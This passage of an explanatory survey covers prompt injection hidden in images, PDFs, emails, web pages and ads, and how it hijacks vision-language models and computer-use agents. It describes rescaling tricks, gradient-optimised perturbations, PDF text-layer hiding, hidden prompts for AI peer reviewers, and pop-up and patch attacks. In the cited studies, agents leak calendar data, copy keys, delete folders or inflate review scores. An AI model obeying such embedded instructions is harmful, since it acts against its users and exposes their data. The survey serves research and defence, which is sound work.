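In the most serious result, a user uploaded a harmless-looking picture to Gemini CLI, and the assistant sent data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker's email address through Zapier, a service that connects applications. Trail of Bits used a Zapier configuration that approved all tool calls automatically. If the software had asked the user before sending the email, the picture alone would not have been enough.

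The command-line tool gave the user no preview of the image. Vertex AI Studio showed the original at full size, so even a careful user would not have seen the smaller version the model received. Trail of Bits recommends that developers limit the size of uploads instead of shrinking them, and that any system that does transform an image show the user the version the model gets. Its main recommendation is to require the user's explicit confirmation before text in an image can start a sensitive tool call.

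The company reported no success rates. Rescaling hides the instruction from the clerk, but the model sees legible lettering once the image has shrunk. Whether the model follows it depends on the same factors as for any other instruction in a picture. The conspicuous wording that Chen and colleagues needed for their best results could, in principle, appear only in the shrunken copy, although they did not test this.

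Trail of Bits warns developers against simply looking for the safest way to shrink images. The later paper *Scale-Induced Semantic Shift in Visual Prompt Injection Against VLMs and Web Agents* (2026) gives a reason. It hides words in finely detailed scenes, such as woven fabric, dense leaves and reptile scales. At full size, the detail obscures the words. Shrinking the image by any method removes the fine detail and leaves the larger areas of light and dark, which can form letters. Weighting every pixel equally would not prevent this, because the words are in the averages themselves.

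The researchers trained an image-generating model to make the images. They generated 5,000 candidates for its training set and kept the 3,269 that passed a check at different scales. For a separate test, they combined 30 hidden instructions with 10 scenes to make 300 images, and fixed them all before trying any on the target models. The test therefore shows how prepared images perform on a system the attacker has never probed. An attacker who adapted the images to the system could do better. One drawback for the attacker is that a person who sees a thumbnail of the image might also see the letters.

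Shrinking is only one way two programs can show different pictures from the same file. *A Wolf in Sheep's Pixels* (2026) uses gain maps, which are extra data in a photo file that set how much a high-dynamic-range screen brightens each part of the picture. Software that ignores the gain map shows a different image from software that applies it.

### Patterns computed from the model

An optimised perturbation needs no lettering. The attacker computes a pattern of small pixel changes that makes a particular output more likely. Let $x$ be the original image, $u$ the user's prompt and $y$ the output the attacker wants. The attacker looks for a change $d$ that solves

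$$\max_{d}\; P(y \mid x+d,\,u) \quad \text{with } |d_i| \le e \text{ for every } i$$

where $d_i$ is the change to one colour value and $e$ is the largest change allowed. If $e$ is 8 on the scale of 0 to 255, no colour value moves by more than about 3%, and the altered picture can look the same as the original.

A language model gives a probability for every possible next token, so an attacker with the weights can calculate how likely the model is to write $y$ without generating any text. At first the probability is close to zero. The attacker then computes the gradient, which shows whether raising or lowering each colour value would make $y$ more likely. The attacker moves every value slightly in that direction, cuts any change larger than $e$ back to $e$, and repeats the calculation on the new image, often hundreds or thousands of times. Developers use the same kind of calculation to train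 models, but they change the weights instead of the input.

Small changes to an image can add up to a large effect on a model's output. A colour image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels has over 3 million values, and changing each one can shift the output slightly in the same direction. An attacker has far fewer options with typed text, because a token can only be replaced with another token, not adjusted by a small amount.

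Attackers seldom know the user's exact prompt, so they usually average the calculation over many plausible prompts to make the image work with most of them.

Bagdasaryan, Hsieh and colleagues used this method for indirect prompt injection in 2023, in *Abusing Images and Sounds for Indirect Instruction Injection in Multi-Modal LLMs*. They altered images for LLaVA, and images and sounds for another open model, PandaGPT. In one version, the model wrote text the attacker had chosen. In another, its first reply contained an instruction, which stayed in the conversation and influenced later replies. *Image Hijacks* (Bailey, Ong and colleagues, 2023) extended the range of goals on LLaVA, with images that could make the model write a specific string, leak its context or ignore its safety training.

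These attacks remain standard tests for open models. *Localize and Neutralize* (2026) evaluates a defence against several attacks, including those from *Image Hijacks* on Qwen2-VL-7B. In one example, a user asks Phi-3-Vision whether there is any food on the table, and the model replies with a sentence the attacker chose in advance, saying that a lonely teddy bear and a toy car are on an empty subway seat. The reply is so unrelated to the question that a user would know at once that something was wrong.

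Self-interpreting images, which appeared in 2025, avoid this problem. The attacker optimises the picture so that the model answers the user's questions about it sensibly but with a chosen slant, such as a political one. For example, a model asked about a photograph of a demonstration could describe the people and banners correctly but present the event as a threat. The perturbation acts as an instruction about how to interpret the picture. It can sometimes achieve what a typed instruction cannot, because the attacker can directly adjust the numbers that reach the model and isn't limited to what words can express.

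An attacker can also delay the effect. *Visual Memory Injection Attacks for Multi-Turn Conversations* describes small changes to an image that let a model behave normally at first, then trigger the attacker's chosen response several turns later. A user who tests the image with one question would find nothing. According to CSO Online's *New image-based prompt injection attack targets multimodal AI models* (2026), CrossMPI, an attack from researchers at Xidian University, uses nearly imperceptible changes to alter how a model interprets both the image and the user's typed request.

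However, *MIRAGE* (2026) notes that users can easily spot the full-screen noise that an earlier attack on web agents required.

### Models whose weights the attacker lacks

The companies behind the leading commercial models keep the weights private, so an attacker targeting one of those models usually has to develop the perturbation on an open model and rely on it working on the commercial one too.

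Transfer often works against image classifiers, which choose from a fixed list of labels. If a classifier has 1,000 labels, an attacker who just wants a wrong one can accept any of 999. A language model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens has $150{,}000^{10} \approx 6 \times 10^{51}$ possible 10-token outputs, and a tool call may need every token in the right place.

The number of possible sequences exaggerates the difficulty, since nearly all of them are nonsense that no model would write. Probabilities are more informative. If the pattern gives each correct token a 90% chance on the new model, assuming all the earlier ones were right, the model has a 12% chance of producing a 20-token output exactly. At 50% per token, the chance is about one in a million. An attacker who only wants a hostile tone has less difficulty, because a vast number of different outputs would work.

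Models also compress images by different amounts, and their vision encoders have different weights and often different training. A pattern computed from one model's gradients can exploit details that another model averages away or never computes.

Researchers increasingly report success rates of 60% to 80% for universal attacks, which use one perturbation for many inputs. In *VisInject*, Liu and Lao (2026) argue that these figures combine cases where the perturbation changes the model's output in some way with cases where the attacker's chosen content actually appears. If an altered invoice makes an accounts assistant misread a date, the output has changed, but a thief needs it to contain the right account number.

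The stricter standard gives much lower figures on commercial models. Transferred perturbations reached at most 10% on the three in *Repeat-After-Me*.

Cisco's AI security researchers reported more success in May 2026, but they started from a picture that already contained the instruction in words. Balakrishnan, Chang and colleagues at Cisco call attacks that write an instruction into an image "typographic prompt injection". Blurring the text hides it from people but usually stops the model from reading it too. Cisco's second study on the subject found that an attacker can make an image too degraded for a person to read and still get a model to follow the instruction, according to SecurityWeek's *Attackers Could Exploit AI Vision Models Using Imperceptible Image Changes*.

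The researchers optimised the images on open embedding models, without using the target models' weights, and then tried them on GPT-4o and Claude, according to Grid the Grey's *Pixel-Level Perturbations Enable Invisible Prompt Injection in Vision-Language Models*. An embedding model converts pictures and text into lists of numbers that a program can compare. An attacker can therefore adjust a blurred picture of an instruction until its numbers are close to those of a readable one. On heavily blurred images, this raised the success rate on Claude from 0% to 28%, according to CraftedSignal (2026), which also credits GPT-4o with stronger safety alignment.

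Cisco's perturbation had less to do than the ones that failed in *Repeat-After-Me*. It only had to restore words already in the picture, and many different models learn to read the same letters. The target model could then follow the instruction in the ordinary way. A pattern with no words has to produce the whole output through one model's particular weights, so there is no reason to expect another model to respond in the same way. The models' age may also matter, since GPT-4o dates from 2024, well before the three models that Chen and colleagues tested.

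A small perturbation can leave a photograph looking untouched, whereas Cisco's images look degraded or noisy, so a person can see that something is there but can't read it. On a scanned invoice, a clerk could easily mistake a noisy patch for a bad scan.

Poor transfer between models does not protect a company that runs an open model unchanged. An attacker who learns which model the company uses can download the same weights and compute the perturbation on an exact copy.

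## Documents that say one thing to people and another to models

An attacker can put an instruction in a part of a document file that never appears on the page, whereas an instruction hidden in a picture has to be somewhere in the image, where a careful person might find it.

Software can get words out of the same file in several ways. It can extract the text layer, which is the characters stored in the file for searching and copying. It can make an image of the page and run OCR on it or pass it to a vision-language model. It can also read material that isn't on the page, such as metadata (the author's name, the title and so on), comments, and alternative text, which describes images for people who can't see them. A person normally sees only the displayed page. In a benign file these readings mostly agree, and an attacker tries to make them differ.

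### PDFs

A PDF stores a page as a list of drawing commands. To show a letter, a command gives a code and a position, and the font supplies the shape for that code. A separate table maps each code to a character so that people can search and copy the text. A viewer draws the shapes, while a text extractor usually reads the table. The PDF standard doesn't require the shapes and the table to match, so a viewer can show an R where the extractor returns an A.

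In *What Users See Is Not What Models Read*, Liu and Ming (2026) identified 25 ways to make a PDF's extracted text differ from its displayed page. They fall into four groups:

- **Hidden text (11 ways):** The file contains text that doesn't show, for example because it is transparent, off the edge of the page or underneath a picture.
- **Missing font information (8):** Viewers can still draw the text, but extractors have to guess the characters, and different extractors guess differently.
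- **Replacement text (3):** The file gives programs other characters to use in place of the visible ones, through features meant for searching and accessibility.
- **Reading order (3):** The file stores the pieces of text in a different order from the page. An extractor might read down the columns of a table that a person would read across, and so attach an amount to the wrong invoice.

Liu and Ming made a test file for each of the 25 methods and ran the files through 16 programs that process PDFs. Adobe Acrobat was vulnerable to the fewest methods, nine, and PDFium, the PDF engine in Google's Chrome browser, was vulnerable to the most, 22.

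They then planted false statements in documents and had seven commercial AI services summarise the documents or answer questions about them. The number of methods that succeeded at least once in ten tries ranged from 12 on Gemini 3 to 21 on GPT-5.4. Most of these succeeded at least eight times in ten. In 1,260 runs on the same documents without the hidden differences, no model repeated the attacker's claim.

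The planted text contained false claims but no instructions. The experiment therefore shows that hidden text reaches models and that they treat it as part of the document, but it does not measure how often they would obey hidden instructions.

The software that prepares the file seems to matter more than the model. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ a lot in ability, but the same 15 methods worked on all three. On GPT-5.4, 21 methods worked through OpenAI's own service and 17 through Microsoft's Azure.

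### Office files, emails and web pages

A Word file is a compressed bundle of smaller files that store the text, comments, pictures and properties separately. Authors can mark text as hidden, and if they track changes, deleted sentences stay in the file until someone accepts the deletion. Spreadsheets can have hidden rows and sheets, and slides can have speaker notes. A person looking at the page usually sees none of this hidden content, and neither does a model that receives an image of the page. A program that extracts the text may return some or all of it, depending on the program's design.

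An email often contains both a formatted and a plain-text version of its message, and the two don't have to match. Mail programs usually show the formatted version, but an assistant's software may read the plain text. The formatted version is written in HTML, the language of web pages, and its styling can make text invisible. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that attackers also use HTML comments, which mail programs don't display, and zero-width characters, which take up no space on the screen. The security company Barracuda described an invoice email with a hidden block instructing the summarising assistant to list a change to the supplier's payment details as a priority.

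For *Hidden prompts in web content*, Saxton (2026) tested a web page on a home system of AI agents. The page imitated a council's notice about bin collections and contained six instructions for AI assistants. One was a visible note. The other five were in these places:

- an HTML comment
- a block of text that the page's styling switched off
- white text on a white background
- the alternative text of an image
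- an element one pixel in size

Some of the instructions were potentially harmful, such as one to email configuration files to an outside address. Another was to say that the £52-a-year bin service was free.

The program that extracted the page's text ignored the styling and dropped the comment and the alternative text, so those two instructions never reached a model. The other four arrived as normal page text, with nothing to show that a person could see only one of them. Another extractor might have returned a different set, since many programs that convert web pages to simpler formats keep alternative text. A screenshot would have contained only the visible note.

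Saxton asked about the bins from a phone, in an automated run, and through a research agent that could run commands, write files and send email. In each case, the model gave the correct prices and collection days, listed the four instructions as untrusted text and followed none of them. Saxton then checked the system and found no new files, tasks, emails or agents.

This was a small test by one person, and the instructions were easy to recognise because a request for configuration files is out of place on a page about bins. Saxton doesn't rely on the models to refuse next time, because another page will be worded differently.

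### The invoice, read two ways

Suppose the supplier's scanned invoice arrives as a PDF. A plain scan has no searchable text, so many scanners run OCR and store the result as an invisible text layer behind the picture. An attacker can write anything in that layer. An accounts assistant that extracts text from the PDF would read the attacker's words as if they were on the invoice, while one that receives page images would never receive them.

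If the attacker uses faint lettering in the supplier's logo instead, only the second assistant is at risk:

| Where the instruction is | Clerk looking at the page | Assistant using extracted text | Assistant using page images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible text layer | Sees nothing | Usually gets it | Doesn't get it |
| Text in a font that draws other letters | Sees harmless words | Usually gets it | Gets the harmless words |
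| Faint lettering in a picture | Probably misses it | Doesn't get it | May get it |
| Metadata | Sees it only by opening the file's properties | Depends on the program | Doesn't get it |
| Visible small print | Can read it | Gets it, unless the page is a plain scan | Gets it if the letters are large enough |

Page images protect the assistant from hidden text only if its software always uses them. When Liu and Ming uploaded one-page files to Gemini's web chat, none of the 25 methods worked, which suggests that the chat was reading images of the pages. When they added harmless pages in front of the page with the hidden text, the methods still failed at 40 and 80 pages, but 21 of them worked at 120. The chat gave no sign that it had started reading the file differently. Liu and Ming suspect that the service switches to extracted text for long files to save money. If so, a supplier could get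 past the protection by putting the invoice at the end of a long bundle of delivery notes.

Text extraction also removes evidence that a filter could use, such as whether the text was white or black. In *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated 29,322 one-page PDFs, including some invoices and receipts, and hid instructions in a third of them. Meta's PromptGuard detector, which received only the extracted text, caught 25% of the 973 injected files in the test set. A detector that Thienpreecha and Subramanian trained on both the words and how the file draws them missed two, but wrongly flagged 78 of 1,946 clean files.

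The comparison favours the second detector because its training files came from the same generator as the test files. It did much worse on some hiding methods it wasn't trained on. For acrostics, which spell out a message with letters spread through ordinary text, it rated the injected file as more suspicious than the clean version only 42% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing.

A developer could compare a document's extracted text with OCR of the page, as Lin (2025) suggests in *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review*. If a paragraph in the extracted text is missing from the OCR output, something is probably wrong. The comparison would miss visible small print, which appears in both, and could miss DeepKeep's distorted lettering, which may appear in neither.

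Harmless files can also fail such a check. Liu and Ming scanned 4,722 academic papers and found that 6.8% had fonts without reliable information about their characters. They inspected 30 of these cases by hand. All were harmless, and most were by-products of common typesetting software.

### Manuscripts and AI reviewers

The best-documented examples of hidden instructions in real files come from scientific papers. Journals and conferences ask other researchers to review each submission, and some reviewers give the PDF to a chatbot. An author can hide an instruction in the file in case this happens.

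The idea of hiding instructions for AI models in academic papers dates from late 2024. *Hey, Neurips and ICML. Time to do some scraping of your submissions* traces it to a Twitter post and a research paper, both intended to expose the weakness. According to *Hidden AI Prompts Trick Academics Into Giving Research Papers Only Positive Comments* (Crouse, 2025), Nikkei reported in July 2025 that 17 papers from 14 institutions in eight countries contained such instructions.

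Lin searched the preprint server arXiv that month and found 18 such papers. Ten contained only a short order to write a positive review, three contained an order to recommend acceptance, and two contained both. The other three contained a detailed outline for the review, listing the strengths to praise and the trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions were identical word for word, which suggests that authors were sharing them.

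The true number is probably higher. Lin could find only instructions that authors had left in public copies, and the files that authors send to conferences are often private.

Some authors defended the instructions as traps for lazy reviewers. Lin doesn't accept this, because a real trap could use a neutral instruction that didn't benefit the author.

The practice has since appeared outside computer science. Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’* (2026) describes an instruction in a biomechanics preprint, written in tiny letters the same colour as the surrounding graph. Nick Brown, who investigates problems in published research, found it by searching the PDF for the word "ignore". The search worked because the instruction was in the PDF's text layer. A person studying the graph would probably have missed it. The instruction wasn't in the journal's version, but the publisher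 still retracted the paper. The authors confirmed inserting the instruction, according to Tomorrow's Publisher's *Retracted paper exposes how hidden prompts can sway AI peer review* (2026).

How much such an instruction changes a review depends heavily on the model. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, had 12 models review 898 papers from three past AI conferences, with and without a hidden order to be positive. A special font displayed the order as harmless words, such as a copyright notice. Li, Xiong and colleagues then took the papers that each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10 and counted how many rose to 8 or more:

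| Model | Share of low-scoring papers raised to 8 or more, by conference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 26% to 94% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 63% to 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% to 8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3% to 5% |

These rates aren't fully comparable, because each model had its own set of low-scoring papers. Gemini-3-Flash tended to give high scores even without the instruction, and its result for one conference rests on only about 40 papers. The instruction's position also mattered. On one set of papers, placing it at the end of the file raised 87% of Gemini-3-Flash's low scores to 8 or more. Repeating the instruction didn't consistently increase its effect.

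The effect also varies from paper to paper. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), researchers added text to 50 rejected papers, and the score changes varied widely even in the review system with the smallest average change. The user's request also matters. In Lin's informal test, hidden orders had no effect when Lin explicitly asked the model for criticism.

An author may be able to raise an AI reviewer's rating without an injection. Gal (2026), in *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community*, used a model to reword abstracts without changing the science. The best version succeeded in about 38% of cases and raised Gemini 3 Flash's ratings by an average of 1.31 points out of 10. A search for hidden text would not catch this, because the reworded abstract is visible and gives the reviewer no new task.

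### How conferences responded

In 2025, after choosing its papers, the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) learned that authors were hiding prompts in papers to get favourable reviews. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls this scientific misconduct, even though ICML had banned reviewers from using language models to write reviews that year. It compares the prompt to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even if reviewers aren't allowed to take it. The organisers found a handful of cases among the accepted papers but didn't reject them because the conference was about a week away. Under the 2026 rules in ICML's *Peer-review Ethics*, a single injection can lead to the rejection of everything its author submitted, whether or not the co-authors knew about it.

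Other conferences acted against hidden instructions. The International Conference on Learning Representations classed them as research misconduct for 2026. In *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), on the Blog of the APA, an author describes having a paper rejected for containing a hidden instruction, apparently after an automatic scan.

ICML then used the same technique on its reviewers. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) explain in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that the organisers drew two phrases for each paper from a list of 170,000 and hid an instruction in its PDF to include both phrases in the review. In tests before the deadline, most models followed the instruction over 80% of the time. The organisers caught 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, from 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use language models. They deleted the reviews and rejected 497 papers connected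 with 398 of those reviewers.

This is rare evidence that hidden text works outside a test, when ordinary people use a model. The count is a minimum, because a reviewer could avoid being counted by rewriting the model's text. However, the instruction was easy to follow, since the model only had to add two phrases to a review it was already writing.

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) did something similar later in 2026. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Sören Auer, a reviewer who sometimes converts PDFs to Word files, saw the organisers' hidden instructions after converting a paper. He thought the paper's authors had planted them and initially rejected it, then withdrew the objection after finding hidden prompts in a second paper.

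### When the document is supposed to give instructions

Even an honest invoice contains some instructions that the assistant should follow. The problem is harder when a document's main purpose is to give instructions, as with a form, a quiz or a readme (the file that explains how to install and use a software project).

Howard (2026) tested this situation in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote*, published in November. Howard made two versions of an algebra quiz that looked identical on the page, each with five problems and an optional challenge. The second version's text layer contained extra material, including a sixth problem, a question about which model was solving the quiz, a request involving a cryptographic signature, and an instruction based on a line from *The Shining*. Howard gave each version to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a fresh session and asked for a complete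 answer sheet.

Claude and Codex both solved only the printed problems on the ordinary version, but on the altered one they also solved the sixth problem, correctly. They ignored the line from the film and the signature request, and neither answer sheet identified the model. Claude wrote on its sheet that the extra problem was in the text layer but not on the printed page, and was included for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes addressed to AI as content rather than instructions, but it still included the solution.

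This too was a small test by an individual, with one run per assistant on each version, so it can't establish a failure rate. But the results make sense, because the assistants rejected the requests that looked out of place in an algebra quiz and accepted the one that looked like part of it. Howard had asked for answers to "the attached" quiz, and the file contained two quizzes, depending on how a program read it. A teacher could easily delete the extra answer, since both assistants had pointed it out, but an extra line on an order form could look just as ordinary and cost money.

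An assistant that refused to act on anything the user can't see would have left out the sixth problem. But legitimate files also contain invisible text, such as the OCR layer behind a scan, and an assistant that ignored it might be unable to read the document. Refusing also wouldn't help with a visible instruction in a long file that the user never opens.

A document is also not suspicious just because it addresses AI systems. Saxton found two real examples that autumn, a readme and a software company's documentation, which told any AI reading it to fetch an index file first. Ghostcommit's rules file exploited the same convention.

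Knowing who wrote the instruction can help. Scott Schlegel, a Louisiana judge whom Techdirt quotes, worries that a court's AI tool may not distinguish directions in the court's own standing order from directions that someone has buried in a filing. A party to a case has no right to direct the court's tools. In July 2026, a plaintiff in Connecticut filed a motion containing an instruction, in tiny white text, for any AI model reviewing it to agree with the filing. The judge in that case noticed, and the plaintiff claimed to have been auditing the court's use of AI.

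An assistant following a readme has to check whether each step serves the installation, even if the project's author wrote the readme. The author is the right person to explain how to install the software, but has no right to the user's passwords. This check may not be enough, because many ordinary installations involve downloading and running a program, and a malicious program can arrive the same way. The assistant would then have to inspect the program or ask the user before running it.

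## Agents that work from screenshots

Computer-use agents see only screenshots and act by clicking and typing. Text that a page never displays can't reach them, so an attacker has to get the injection displayed on the screen. This is often easy, because many web pages show material from strangers.

### One cycle

Suppose the accounts assistant has to fetch an invoice from a supplier's website. Its software takes a screenshot and sends it to the model with the clerk's request and a record of the earlier steps. The model replies with a short explanation and an action, such as a click at a certain point on the screen. An ordinary program called a parser picks out the action and discards the explanation. Another program moves the mouse and clicks. The page changes, the software takes a new screenshot, and the cycle starts again.

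Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHijack*, write the cycle as three functions:

$$y_t = M(I_t, b, h_t), \qquad a_t = P(y_t), \qquad E_{t+1} = T(E_t, a_t)$$

The model $M$ turns the screenshot $I_t$, the user's task $b$ and the history $h_t$ into a reply $y_t$. The parser $P$ turns the reply into an action $a_t$. Executing the action, a step written $T$, changes the computer's state from $E_t$ to $E_{t+1}$. An attacker who controls part of the screen can change $I_t$, but does damage only if the effect persists through parsing and execution.

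A browser agent goes through the same cycle with more information. In *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write that a computer-use agent usually chooses screen coordinates, while a browser agent also gets a numbered list of the page's buttons, links and fields, taken from its code. The model can then reply with "click 21", and the software finds the element with that number.

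The page's code can help the agent because it contains the address behind each button, which a screenshot doesn't show. But the code can also repeat an injected instruction as typed text, and the models that Zhang, Baroian and colleagues tested gave typed instructions more weight than the same words in a picture.

### Who else controls the screen

A legitimate website can display an attacker's text or images. Advertisers fill its ad slots, merchants upload product photos, and users write comments and reviews. For example, WASP, a set of tests for web agents, places injected instructions in Reddit comments. These contributors cannot change the site's own buttons or code, but a screenshot combines their content with the site's in one image, and the pixels do not record who supplied which part.

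Pop-ups give an attacker a more prominent position. *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups* (Zhang, Yu and Yang, 2024) lists several ways to place one: buying an advertisement, exploiting a flaw in a website to run a script on its pages, or emailing a clickable image.

### The 2024 pop-up study

Zhang, Yu and Yang tested five commercial models, from GPT-4 Turbo to the second version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 50 desktop tasks and 72 web tasks. Whenever the screen had room, they added a pop-up containing a short summary of the user's request, an instruction to click at a stated place, and a fake "OK" button. On average, the agents clicked it in 86% of the steps where it appeared. They clicked blank pop-ups in less than 4% of steps, so they were responding to the words.

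The 86% rate depends on the attacker knowing what the user has asked for and where on the screen the advertisement will appear, which an advertiser normally doesn't know. When the attacker had to guess the request from the rest of the screen, the rate for GPT-4 Turbo working from plain screenshots fell from 93% to 54%. The rate for GPT-4o, which worked on web pages with numbered elements, fell from 62% to 8%. A general instruction to "click here", without coordinates, reduced GPT-4 Turbo's rate to 11%, because the model had trouble locating the pop-up.

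GPT-4 Turbo clicked a fake virus warning in 90% of steps, even though an attacker needs no knowledge of the user to write one. GPT-4o clicked it in only 1%. Zhang, Yu and Yang suggest that agents given numbered elements resisted better because they also received the warning as text, which safety training had taught them to distrust.

The pop-ups had no malicious page or file behind them, and the test software ignored any click and carried on, so the study measured distraction. Counting clicks by step can also make an attack look weaker than it is, because a single click may be enough to install malware. In one variation, GPT-4 Turbo clicked in 10% of steps but at least once in 44% of tasks.

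### VPI-Bench

*VPI-Bench* (Cao, Lim and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the ICLR conference in 2026, studies what happens after the agent clicks. Its 306 test cases use imitations of five services, with the injected instruction placed in a pop-up on Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, in a chat message on Messenger, or in an email. The instructions are all plainly visible because the benchmark assumes that the user has left the agent to work alone.

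A typical user asked the agent to find the cheapest pair of glasses. The attacker's task might be to find a file with bank details and copy it into a form, upload a document and delete the original, or run commands on the computer. Cao and colleagues counted an attack as attempted if the agent did anything towards the attacker's task, and as successful only if it finished the task. Three language models judged each run by majority vote. On 100 runs that people had also labelled, the majority vote matched the human labels 98% of the time for attempts and 95% for completion.

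They tested eight agents. Two were Claude models in Anthropic's computer-use software, with access to the whole machine. The other six ran in Browser Use, an open-source browser agent. The table gives the percentages of attacks attempted and completed for four of the eight:

| Agent | Amazon | Booking.com | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, computer use | 6 / 4 | 18 / 12 | 1 / 0 | 54 / 51 | 46 / 45 |
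| Claude Sonnet 3.7, computer use | 48 / 32 | 59 / 37 | 19 / 17 | 59 / 46 | 38 / 37 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, browser | 100 / 100 | 100 / 98 | 100 / 96 | 23 / 17 | 42 / 37 |
| GPT-5, browser | 100 / 96 | 100 / 84 | 100 / 96 | 80 / 77 | 57 / 50 |

Sonnet 3.7 was tested as both a browser agent and a computer-use agent. The browser agent was far easier to hijack on the three sites with pop-ups, but the computer-use agent was easier to hijack on Messenger. Cao and colleagues attribute the computer-use agent's greater resistance on the pop-up sites to defences in Anthropic's software, which Browser Use lacked. The comparison can't confirm this, because the browser agent also received the page's code, and attacks on it targeted files in Google Drive instead of files on the computer.

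Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted 97% of the attacks when the user asked it to reply to emails, but 17% when the user asked only for a summary. Cao and colleagues explain that an injected instruction to send something looks plausible to an agent that is already writing emails. This may partly explain why the computer-use agents seldom fell for pop-ups on the BBC site, where the user wanted a news summary.

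### A picture in an advertisement slot

The attacks in VPI-Bench would look suspicious to anyone watching. *MIRAGE* (June 2026) tests whether an advertiser could hijack an agent with a picture that looks normal. The attacker can change only a region of about 300 by 300 pixels, roughly a tenth of the screenshot.

The attack starts from an ordinary picture and uses an image-generating model to redraw it slightly. At each step, gradients from the agent's model guide the changes towards making the agent give a reply the attacker has chosen. The attacker also makes small changes to the darkest 30% of the pixels, where people are least likely to notice them. One picture takes about an hour to compute.

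The researchers explain how such a small region can dominate a page with the mechanism known as attention. When the model computes its next word, it gives each visual token a score $s_i$ and converts the scores to weights:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}+\dots+e^{s_n}}$$

The attention weights add up to 1, so raising some of them lowers the rest. Suppose the attacker's picture supplies a tenth of the tokens, and each scores 5 points higher than the tokens elsewhere. Each picture token then gets $e^5$, or about 148, times the weight of a token elsewhere. The picture as a whole gets around 94% of the weight, and the rest of the page has little influence. This is a simplification, because a real model repeats the calculation many times with different scores.

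The main tests used SeeAct, an open-source web agent that describes its next action in words, then matches the description to an element on the page. In one example, the user wanted to add *The Wire* to a watchlist, and the attacker wanted the agent to click a button in an advertisement. Across four open models, the agent described the attacker's action in 95% to 98% of cases and chose the exact element the attacker wanted in 70% to 97%. With written instructions in the same region, those rates were at most 36% and 27%.

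These results come from stored screenshots, so the page always looked exactly as it had when the attacker computed the picture, and no browser carried out the action. The evidence that people wouldn't notice the attack is also limited. Thirty participants compared pairs of screenshots, one from MIRAGE and one from another attack, and chose the one that looked malicious. They chose MIRAGE in 22 of 300 comparisons. MIRAGE was therefore less conspicuous than the other attacks, some of which put a pop-up or visible noise on the page, but a person who saw only the MIRAGE screenshot might still find it odd.

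### From a reply to a changed computer

AgentHijack (September 2026) places a computed picture, called a patch, on a live web page and records how far the attack progresses. The attacker wants the agent to open a terminal, a window for typing commands, and run a command that copies a private key, deletes a folder or stops a service. Liu and colleagues combined 15 such goals with two web pages and four harmless user tasks, then ran the resulting 120 cases on each of five open models, for a total of 600. They computed a separate patch for each model from that model's weights.

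They report three success rates:

- **Target string, 84.5%:** The model's reply contained the attacker's whole string. They measured this on stored screenshots, before putting the patch online.
- **Parsed action, 47.0%:** In the live run, the parser recognised the reply as the attacker's action.
- **Changed environment, 20.3%:** A check of the computer afterwards found the intended change, such as a copied key.

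Two things changed between the first measure and the second. The live page reached the model through a browser, which can alter the picture by redrawing, cropping or compressing it. The reply also had to be in a form that the parser accepted, and some models produced explanations or broken fragments of the command. The figures don't separate the effects of these changes, so the parser may have blocked few attacks.

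The later losses happened during execution. Even after the right action was parsed, the agent had to open the terminal, make sure it was the active window, and type the whole command in the right order. Some agents clicked in the wrong place or went back to the user's task.

| Model | Target string | Parsed action | Changed environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 89% | 67% | 56% |
| Aguvis-7B | 83% | 50% | 25% |
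| Qwen3.5-9B | 71% | 43% | 14% |
| EvoCUA-8B | 79% | 50% | 7% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 100% | 25% | 0% |

Qwen3.5-4B accounts for 67 of the 122 complete successes. Without it, the final rate would be 11%. UI-TARS produced the attacker's string every time but never did any damage, so a test that checked only the models' replies would have made it look like the most vulnerable of the five models, when it was actually the least.

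The user tasks made the attack somewhat easier because all four already required the agent to open a terminal. But the patch was very sensitive to position. In a separate test, it produced the string in 11 of 12 attempts at the position Liu and colleagues had computed it for, and in none of 96 attempts at eight other positions. This looked like a serious obstacle to using such attacks on real sites, because an advertiser seldom controls exactly where a picture appears.

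### A pattern that survives a changing page

WebMirage, an attack published a month later, largely removes that obstacle for a simpler goal. Han, Li and colleagues (2026) describe it in *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution*. The attacker controls one picture on a page, such as a product photo in a shop's search results, and tries to make the agent choose that product.

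Search results move around, so the attacker's product may be number 3 in the agent's list on one visit and number 7 on the next. A pattern that always produces "click 3" will often select a rival's product. Han and colleagues therefore computed the pattern over many versions of the page, varying the neighbouring products and the position of the attacker's picture. For each version, they used the number the attacker's product would have as the target.

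The researchers also exploited the agent's parser. They analysed the agent's code to find which parts of the model's reply the browser would act on, and targeted only those parts. This cut the average target output from 88 tokens to fewer than 10 and raised the success rate from 70% to 92%.

An attack succeeded if the browser clicked on the attacker's item. On the page arrangements used to compute the pattern, the success rate averaged 91.9% across four agent set-ups, compared with 17.4% for the best earlier attack. On new arrangements of the public sites, the rate was typically 2 to 8 percentage points lower. The attack worked less well with smaller pictures and on tasks that depended on written details, such as a babysitter's experience.

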